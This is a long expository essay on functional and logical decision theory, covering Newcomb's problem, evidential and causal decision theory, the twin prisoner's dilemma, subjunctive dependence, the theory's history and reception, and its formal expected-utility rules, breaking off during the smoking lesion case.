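# Choosing the output of one's own algorithm: functional and logical decision theory

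## Newcomb's problem and the argument from dominance

According to functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent should ask which output of her own decision algorithm would turn out best, where the algorithm is the rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for the two main competing theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. FDT and two older theories, timeless and updateless decision theory, belong to a family called logical decision theories. Much of the disagreement between all these theories concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes, and cases with a similar structure.

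### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Some time ago, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. The predictor has been right 99% of the time and has since gone away. The agent knows all of this.

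| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The problem includes conditions that rule out easy ways around it. In Nozick's version, the predictor also leaves box B empty if it foresees that the agent will let a random event decide for her, so tossing a coin doesn't help. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds several more conditions. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes. She plays only once, so she has no reputation to build. Box B is full for 99% of the people who take one box and empty for 99% of those who take both. Nothing the agent knows about herself gives her reason to think that the predictor is more or less accurate with her than with anyone else.

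People disagree about what she should do, and often find the other side's answer silly. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), by the columnist Martin Gardner, gives Nozick's tally of letters from *Scientific American* readers. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take only box B and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean the other way, with 39.0% favoring both boxes and 31.2% favoring one in a 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

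### The case for both boxes

Box B is already full or already empty. If it is full, taking only box B pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking only box B pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000. In each case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and she can see this without knowing how likely each case is.

This is an argument from dominance. One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, given what is held fixed in the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the usual condition as "holding constant the rest of the world's state". Here the argument holds fixed the contents of box B. It compares taking both boxes with taking only B when B is full, and again when B is empty. It never compares taking only B when B is full with taking both boxes when B is empty, although nearly everybody gets one of those two outcomes.

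The argument therefore depends on what is held fixed, and a bad choice can make an unsound argument look convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to hold fixed whether he passes, since studying would change that.

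Newcomb's problem itself looks different if one sorts the possibilities differently. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the table above beside a second one, whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken":

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

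The four payoffs are the same and the dominance has vanished. Taking one box is far better in the first column and far worse in the second. A defender of two boxes therefore needs a reason for preferring the first table, and has one. The agent can do nothing now about what is in box B. But given what is in it, her choice does decide whether the predictor turns out correct: if B is full, she makes the prediction true by leaving the thousand and false by taking it. To read across the second table is to let the contents of the box change along with her choice. (FDT has a dominance principle of its own, which holds something else fixed.)

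### The case for one box

The rival argument starts from expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, one takes each outcome it might have, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability if one chooses the option, and adds up the results. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and for simplicity dollars can stand in for it. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

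- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000.

One box wins by $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the first sum, which is a slip; they give the correct $990,000 a few pages later.)

Taking only box B has the higher expected value even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. If the predictor's accuracy is p, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. The two are equal when p × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, so p = 0.5005. Taking only box B is therefore better on this calculation if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general formula for the break-even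 accuracy as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one.

Predicting the agent's choice with more than 50.05% accuracy does not require science fiction, since a person who thinks somewhat as the agent does could manage it. Lewis argued on this ground that the prisoner's dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems side by side, because each prisoner's choice serves as a rough forecast of the other's. In the dilemma, two separated people each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis also pointed out that the forecast could come at the same time as the choice or afterwards, so long as the agent's act has no effect on it.

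### Evidential and causal decision theory

The calculation in favor of taking one box used the probability that box B is full *given that* the agent takes one box, 0.99, and the probability that it is full given that she takes both, 0.01. These probabilities differ so much because her choice is excellent evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that these conditional probabilities are the right ones to use. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had performed. If she learned that she had left the thousand behind, she could expect to receive the million, so she should take only box B.

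Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A causal decision theorist also maximises expected utility, but feeds different probabilities into the sum. Let q be the agent's probability that box B is full. Taking one box does not put money in it and taking both does not remove any, so q has to be the same whichever act she considers:

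- Only box B: q × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of q, so the calculation restates the dominance argument. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce calls taking one box the *auspicious* act, because it is a sign of good things, and taking both the *efficacious* act, because it helps bring a benefit about. Most auspicious acts are also efficacious, since they indicate good results by causing them.

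In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1980) noted that an agent who has taken both boxes should therefore bet that she will not find the million, though she should have bet that she would if she had taken only one. He thought this gave her nothing to regret, since choosing otherwise would have changed the fair odds on such a bet but not what was in the boxes.

The causal verdict assumes that the agent's act has no influence on the box, and Neal doubts that this holds when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If a good enough simulation is conscious, a deliberating agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. If the predictor relies on ordinary statistical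 patterns, he would take both boxes.

Nozick's reason for preferring causes to evidence was a case about inherited disease, which he retells in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of a genetic disease, or T, who did not carry the gene. The gene also brings a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to playing baseball. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die in his thirties, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's choice gives him evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it.

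Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes people to love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist smokes. An evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. Some defenders of EDT argue that it can recommend smoking, for instance because an agent who already notices her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting up. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the versions of EDT that recommend smoking for such reasons also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so agents who follow them miss out on the million.

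Nozick thought the disease case supported taking two boxes, but not conclusively. He wrote that a clear case resembling a hard one does not settle the hard one, because whatever makes the second case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Someone who wants to take one box can reasonably ask whether it matters that the disease case involves a gene rather than a predictor.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

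One-boxers argue more directly from the results. Nearly all of them leave with a million dollars, while nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand, so they question whether two-boxing is the smart choice.

Lewis, a two-boxer, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he and his side never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they came to choose. He quoted the moral Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew in 1978, that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, the irrational will get rich. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since the money is there before anyone acts irrationally.

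Joyce has a character named Rachel give the same answer. Rachel has taken her $1,000, while her friend Irene refused hers and became a millionaire. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but only because she would then have been offered what Irene was offered, and Irene still passed up $1,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replaces the predictor with an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes one box every month will grow much richer than a green-eyed person who takes both, but nobody would conclude that she chooses better, because she had better opportunities and took less than she could have each time. Wells argues that if the predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers are rich for the same kind of reason, namely that they tend to have the neural property the predictor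 rewards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the exchange between Rachel and Irene in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the site Read the Sequences, but does not accept the comparison. A being who paid people for their genes, or for picking options in alphabetical order, would be rewarding something other than good choices. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it predicts will take one box, whatever reasoning leads to that choice. Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, which Rachel could have made too. A causal decision theorist will answer that the box was already empty when Rachel chose, so taking only that box would have left her with nothing.

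Lewis did not think his reply could convert anybody, and he called the dispute a standoff. An evidential theorist counts a choice as rational if it would be the best news. Once she expects a million to accompany one of the choices, that choice is rational by her standard, so she cannot agree that the million was a prize for irrationality. Wells identifies a matching weakness on the one-boxers' side. Arguing that taking one box is rational because it has the higher expected return assumes the evidential way of calculating returns.

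One-boxers' greater winnings are not enough to vindicate EDT in any case. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the evidential theorist's success in Newcomb problems fails to generalise. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, those who abstain give up the pleasure of smoking and are no healthier for it. An agent who took one box and also smoked would do better across the two problems than a follower of either evidential or causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper held that no rational agent could consistently do both, because in each problem her act cannot affect whether she gets the million, and she chooses only whether to take a sure thousand.

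Yet a causal decision theorist treats the two problems differently if she can commit herself early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her two binding promises. The first, offered before the predictor examines her, would commit her to taking one box. She signs it, because signing will cause the predictor to fill box B. The second would commit her never to smoke. She declines it, because no promise of hers will affect the lesion. So a causal decision theorist does distinguish the predictor from the lesion, but only while she can still influence the prediction. Is there a principled way to act on that difference after the prediction has been made, and so to take one box without treating every correlation as a reason to act?

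## The claim that a choice settles an algorithm's output

Functional decision theorists think the predictor and the lesion still differ after the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the agent's way of deciding would lead it to choose and the lesion did not. Their reasoning has four steps.

1. The agent decides by following a rule, her decision algorithm.
2. Such a rule is a function in the mathematical sense, so for any given input it has exactly one output. There is a single fact about what it returns, given everything she now believes, wants and sees. She doesn't know this fact yet, since she is still deliberating.
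3. Her act reflects that fact, because her body does what the rule returns. An accurate prediction reflects it too, because the predictor had to work out what the rule would return.
4. So in weighing her options she should ask which output would be best, counting everything that reflects the output, wherever and whenever it happens.

The theory is named after the mathematical sense of "function", according to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. An agent who sometimes tosses a coin also fits the description if the result of the toss counts as one of her observations.

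In Newcomb's problem this agent compares two cases. If her function returns "one box", she takes only box B, and the predictor has very probably foreseen this and put the million in it. If her function returns "both boxes", she takes both, and the predictor has very probably foreseen this and left box B empty. She prefers the first case, so she takes only box B. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion neither runs her function nor examines it, so her chance of cancer is the same in both cases, and she smokes. Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose both to take one box and to smoke.

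A causal decision theorist can agree that she follows a rule, that the rule has one output, and that the prediction almost certainly matches it. But she says it doesn't follow from this match that she should weigh her options as if she were settling both her act and the prediction.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The disagreement is easiest to see in a case with no predictor. In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs, and the twin's mirror them:

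| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. A causal reasoner thinks that her choice doesn't affect her twin's, and that defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whether her twin cooperates or defects. So she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

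A functional reasoner thinks: "She and I are both going through this same reasoning, and how it ends is still open. If it ends in cooperation, we both cooperate and I get a million dollars; if it ends in defection, we both defect and I get a thousand. I prefer the million, so it ends in cooperation." Her twin reaches the same conclusion, and each gets $1,000,000. Neither is being generous, since each considers only her own payoff.

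*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a version with two identical deterministic agents. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Causal reasoning favours defecting here as well. Soares and Fallenstein think this is the right answer for a programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying but before the game, since her change leaves the copy as it was. But if she is writing the algorithm that both agents will run, she should make it cooperate. Functional decision theorists hold that an agent deciding during the game is in the same position as the programmer writing the shared algorithm, because the copy will reach whatever conclusion the agent reaches.

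The twin need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same choice 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The two are equal when the chance of a match is 75%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the extra payoff from defecting is larger relative to the gain from mutual cooperation.

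The argument does not favour cooperating with everybody either. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) applies timeless decision theory to the prisoner's dilemma. An agent who follows the theory will defect if she knows that her opponent cooperates no matter what. She will also defect against a stranger if she has no reason to think that the stranger reasons as she does. Her conclusion then implies nothing about the other player's, so the ordinary dominance argument applies again.

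Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to groups. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know it, each votes only if she already expects the other nine to. If they all follow FDT, each sees that the others are reasoning the same way, so all ten vote and each gains $999,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the idea to a single person over time. Someone who hates exercise but badly wants to be fit faces much the same decision every week, so she should assume that if she goes to the gym today, she will keep going. This is a looser use of the idea, because next week she will remember whether she went and may be more tired, so the input to her function will have changed. Yudkowsky and Soares require that there be no relevant differences between the two decisions, which is hard to satisfy in real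 life.

### Two calculators and subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link between the twins by comparing them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. She can't be certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit, but her inference is good even if neither calculator influences the other.

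An obvious reply is that the calculators agree because they have a common cause, since people built both to designs with a shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by moving the calculators to different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, without a shared history to explain it.

Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, with a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state in which each machine starts but hasn't done the multiplication. By the usual rules for reasoning about causes, nothing further the observer learns about the Mars machine should bear on the Venus machine, because any common cause has already been taken into account. Yet an observer who sees 56,088 on Mars can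 predict what Venus will show, because the remaining uncertainty is about the same arithmetic in both places.

Altair illustrates the mistake of ignoring this with a numerical example. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have had no contact, each build a machine and set it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Before calculating the product, one might give even odds that its third digit is odd. If the Chinese machine then shows an odd third digit, the probability that the Mayan machine will too should rise to very nearly 100%, but a causal diagram with no link between the machines leaves it at 50%. Altair's remedy, which comes from Yudkowsky, is to add the unknown product to the diagram as a separate node, with an arrow to each machine.

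These examples give good reason to think that a mathematical fact can link things that have no causal connection, but they don't show that anyone should choose as though she were settling such a fact. An evidential decision theorist also expects the displays to agree, and she also cooperates with her twin, because her cooperating would be evidence that the twin has cooperated too. To distinguish their view from hers, functional decision theorists need to say which connections matter for choice.

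Yudkowsky and Soares call the connections that matter *subjunctive dependence*. On their account, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. If the function's output were different, both systems' results would differ in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what a function is, or whether it exists apart from the systems that compute it.

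Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the display, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. (The scribe does no arithmetic herself, so the working idea is somewhat wider than the definition and includes whatever would have been different if the output had been different.) Mere correlation doesn't qualify. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

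FDT has the same form as CDT but replaces causal dependence with the wider relation of subjunctive dependence. A causal decision theorist imagines her act changing, along with everything it causes, while a functional decision theorist imagines the output of her decision function changing, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it. Both keep the rest of the world as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares also put the contrast in terms of types and tokens, a distinction they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The word "noon" contains two tokens of a single type of letter, "o". Similarly, the agent's act and her twin's act are two tokens of one type, the output of their shared function. Under CDT the agent considers changing her own token, while under FDT she considers changing the type.

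Whether a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure is harder to settle than whether a twin's choice does. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, count a prediction as dependent even when the predictor knows nothing about how the agent thinks. In their example, Death consults an appointment book that lists where each person will be. They argue that as long as the agent believes the book is reliable about where she will be, she should regard its contents as depending on her decision procedure.

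A different predictor, also in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, goes only by eye colour. Of blue-eyed people, 99% take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a blue-eyed follower of FDT knows that the predictor looked at her eyes and nothing else. She concludes that the forecast doesn't depend on her algorithm, and she takes both boxes. So a good record of forecasts isn't enough. What counts is why the forecasts come out right, and the example of the appointment book leaves that unexplained. (Where to draw this line is one of the main disputes about the theory.)

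### What the claim does not require

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an earlier prediction's dependence on a later choice is backward causation, although it may sound like it. Fiona, the agent who follows FDT in their examples, knows that information cannot travel back in time and doesn't believe that her act sends a physical signal to the prediction. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine herself acting differently while the output of her function stays the same. Levinstein and Soares add that the predictor could have made the prediction before the agent was born.

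Fiona also assumes that her function always returns the same action on the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 always has the same sum. She therefore gives almost no weight to outcomes in which her action differs from a competent prediction of it. With a 99% accurate predictor, these outcomes can still occur, but only when the predictor makes a mistake.

Defenders of the idea differ in how strongly they word it. Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary from 2009 begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Levinstein and Soares drop the "as though" and write that the agent controls her algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect, and therefore controls the algorithm her twin runs, which is the same one. Both wordings give the same advice, but the stronger one invites the objection that nobody controls an output that is already mathematically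 fixed.

The claim makes no difference in most everyday decisions. When an agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, followers of FDT, CDT and EDT make the same choice. They choose differently when other people or devices predict what the agent will do or reason as she does, or when a background factor influences both her act and the result she cares about.

### How the idea developed

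In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended superrationality, the idea that fully rational players in a symmetrical game will all reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if everybody chooses it. Altair names this as the inspiration for timeless decision theory. Superrationality fits the twins well, but it had to be extended to cover Newcomb's predictor, who isn't playing the same game as the agent.

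According to Altair, Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) offered similar solutions to the paradoxes. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and they use it to show how far FDT departs from both EDT and CDT. Some academic philosophers were developing related ideas, including Wolfgang Spohn, who proposed adding the agent's intention to the causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, above both the act and the prediction. Altair objects that Spohn's 2003 theory still does not produce mutual cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

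The next steps took place on the discussion site LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had talked about a timeless decision theory without publishing it. In 2009 Wei Dai lost patience and wrote up an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI with source code S that receives an input X and must return an output. If the AI returns Y instead of Z, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y. The same is true of a program that, with that input, calls differently written code that always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical world as one more program with S running somewhere inside it, so the AI should return whatever output makes the programs it cares about run the way it most prefers.

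In most decision theories, an agent revises its probabilities when it observes something, and then chooses. Dai's agent picks a response to the observation without first discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out, which is why the proposal became known as updateless decision theory. The agent also needs some way to form beliefs about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. Dai acknowledged that the proposal lacked one and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine".

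Yudkowsky responded the same August with the summary that contains the Mars and Venus calculators, and followed it in 2010 with a full manuscript, *Timeless Decision Theory*. The manuscript's main contribution was the technique that Altair applies to the ancient calculators, which is to include the unknown output of the agent's own computation in a causal diagram. Causal decision theorists can then imagine a changed output with the methods they already use to imagine a changed act.

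In a 2014 report and a shorter 2015 conference version, Soares and Fallenstein wrote with artificial agents in mind, which may have to deal with exact copies of themselves or with programmers who know their inner workings. They single out two advances. One is to evaluate a whole policy, a rule assigning an action to each thing the agent might observe, where older theories evaluate single acts. The other is to use *logical counterfactuals*, suppositions about what would happen if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output. Soares and Fallenstein also say that no satisfactory theory of such suppositions exists.

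The name "functional decision theory" came from an earlier announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (March 2017), which introduced *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Yudkowsky and Soares had already drafted a longer paper of their own, and MIRI explains that the Damascus paper grew out of material cut from its early drafts. The longer paper gives the general account of subjunctive dependence and a single rule of choice based on it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concentrates on cases in which CDT's advice is unstable or leaves the agent worse off, and its slogan for the alternative is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The Damascus paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020.

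### Who accepts it

The longer paper had more trouble with journals. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed it, published his report in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended letting the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz separates the reasons the theory has had difficulty gaining acceptance among academic philosophers from his own reasons for thinking it false.

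A few philosophers have worked on the theory's difficulties in detail. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, concentrates on the one that its proponents admit, the lack of an account of what would be true if a function returned something it cannot return. Very few academics seem to accept the theory, however. A hostile essay of 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, originally allowed for a single adherent among academic decision theorists, Levinstein, who co-wrote the theory's only paper in a leading philosophy journal. A correction then reported that Levinstein does not accept the theory either, and put the number at "literally zero".

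One LessWrong commenter disputed this way of counting, arguing that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies or at research organisations outside universities, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. Neither side offered a survey, and the commenter did not name any of these philosophers. Both claims could be true, since the first is about academic decision theorists and the commenter was describing philosophers who work elsewhere.

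Sympathisers often hedge too. In a 2026 discussion titled *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, one commenter said that, as they understood it, MIRI researchers were confident that the right theory belongs to the logical family but regarded FDT as one formal version with known faults. The commenter also quoted Dai, who thinks this line of work has turned one major open problem into "a whole bunch more" and is no longer sure that updateless decision theory is on the right track.

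## How the expected value of an output is calculated

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can agree about how much every outcome is worth and still choose differently, because they disagree about what to imagine when they ask where an action would lead. All of them maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action a in the most general way, one calculates the following product for each outcome o that might result, then adds up the products:

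P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and x is whatever the agent has observed. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o occurs in the hypothetical situation where she takes action a after observing x. The hooked arrow means roughly "if she did this, that would follow", but its exact meaning differs between theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the main division with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Someone who learns that a sensible agent picked up the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she took the $100, she would have been $99 poorer had she taken the $1 instead. EDT relies on the first kind of reasoning. CDT and FDT both rely on the second, but they differ over what else to imagine changing along with the act.

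### The three rules

Each rule tells the agent to choose the action a that makes the expression beside it as large as possible:

- EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its probability-weighted average given whatever follows the bar. ACT is a variable for what the agent's body does, and OBS is a variable for what she sees. P is the probability distribution that represents her beliefs. G is a graph of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. In the last rule, FDT(P, G, x) is also a variable, which stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on the inputs P, G and x.

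An agent who follows EDT, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Eve, needs only P. To evaluate an action, she keeps the possibilities in which she performs it, discards the others, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is called conditioning, and it preserves every correlation between her act and the rest of the world, whatever its source. If she is certain that she won't perform an action, no possibilities are left, so the rule skips any action with a probability of zero. As a result, one can make Eve do anything by making her certain beforehand that she will do it.

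Carl, who follows CDT, also needs a graph of causes. The *do* operator in his rule comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out do(ACT = a), Carl sets ACT to a and cuts the arrows that lead into it. He then follows the arrows that lead out of it and recalculates every variable they reach. Everything else keeps the probability it had. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes such a graph as a list of equations, one for each variable. Intervening on the act means deleting the equation that normally determines it and putting the chosen value wherever the act appears in the other equations.

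Fiona, who follows FDT, uses the same operator on a different variable. She sets the output of her decision function, and the arrows from that node lead to her act and to anything else that subjunctively depends on the function. (She also handles observations differently: Carl conditions on what he sees, while what Fiona sees determines which output node she sets.)

### From beliefs to an action

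Fiona's procedure has five steps.

1. She starts with her beliefs P, her graph G and her observation x.
2. She finds the node in G that stands for the output of her function on exactly those inputs.
3. For each available action, she sets that node to the action, cuts any arrows into it, and recalculates everything downstream.
4. She works out the expected utility in each of the altered models.
5. She performs the action whose model has the highest expected utility.

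Fiona can carry out step 2 without already knowing her answer. She needs only a name for it, much as a person can write "let s be the sum of these numbers" and reason about s before adding them up. The model has to contain a variable whose name refers to the model itself, which is possible because a finite description can include a description of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938. His second recursion theorem shows how to construct a program that contains an accurate representation of its own text and calculates with it. Programmers call the technique quining and use it to write programs that print their own source code.

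A more serious difficulty is that Fiona must already have a graph whose arrows specify what else changes when her output changes. A more direct version of FDT would use an operator that Yudkowsky and Soares call *true*, which would take any logical or mathematical sentence and revise P to describe how things would stand if that sentence were true. For example, it could be used to calculate how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Fiona would use it to work out what the world would be like if her function returned "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define this operator, so they require the graph, which lets Fiona use Pearl's operator instead. They add that someone might find a way to condition on logical facts, which would give an evidential version of FDT. That would require probabilities conditional on false mathematical sentences,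 which nobody has yet defined.

Carl also has to be given his graph, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. No one has done the same for Fiona's non-causal arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The formula therefore cannot settle a disputed case. It favours taking one box if the graph has an arrow from the output to the prediction and two if it doesn't, so an argument for one box has to justify that arrow.

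### Newcomb's problem on the graph

Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem includes a variable for his predisposition, meaning whether he is the kind of person who takes one box or two. An arrow runs from it to his act, and arrows also lead from it, through the prediction, to the contents of box B. His winnings depend on his act and on what is in box B. Setting ACT to either "one box" or "both boxes" cuts the arrow from his predisposition to his act, so the probability that box B is full doesn't change. He therefore expects $1,000 more from taking both.

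Fiona's graph has nearly the same shape, but the output of her function replaces the predisposition, and she intervenes on that output. Another variable represents whether the predictor gets this case right, which has a probability of 0.99. If she sets the output to "one box", her act becomes "one box" and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. If she sets it to "both boxes", her act becomes "both boxes" and the probability falls to 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box, and this case does not distinguish the two theories.

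To evaluate taking both boxes, Fiona sets the output node to "both boxes", however improbable she thinks that is, and recalculates what follows from it. In that model, box B is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer the objection that Fiona should take the other thousand too, since she can predict that she will take one box and is therefore already 99% sure that the million is there. Her confidence about what she will do plays no part in the comparison. Her belief that box B is full depends on her function returning "one box", so she cannot keep that belief while she imagines the function returning something else.

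The graph can also represent weaker links. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph they want, the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and on a separate random variable. With the payoffs from their game between identical agents, setting the algorithm's output to "cooperate" gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein say it is not at all clear how to get such a graph from a detailed physical model of the world, which would describe molecules and not algorithms. CDT has a milder form of this problem, since a person's act is not a single item in a physical model either.

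### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT differ on the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and the agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion.

For Eve and Carl, this is Newcomb's problem with different labels but the same odds and stakes. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, the lesion to a predisposition to take both, and death to an empty box. So Eve refrains and Carl smokes, by the same calculations as before.

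A made-up population shows how much their calculations differ. Suppose that half the people have the lesion, and that all of them smoke and nobody else does. Then 99% of smokers get cancer, compared with 1% of non-smokers, and Eve uses these two figures. But half the population would get cancer whether everybody was forced to smoke or everybody was stopped from smoking. Carl compares these two situations and finds no difference in the cancer rate.

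Fiona needs a different graph here from the one she used in Newcomb's problem. That graph has an arrow from her function's output to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what her function would return before filling the box. Here, nothing works out what her function returns before the cancer develops, so the new graph has no arrow from the output to the cancer. It still has an arrow from the output to her act.

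In the full calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona two possible sets of preferences, because the lesion changes what people like. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Each set of preferences gives her a different decision function, and the lesion determines which function controls her body. She doesn't know which one she is running.

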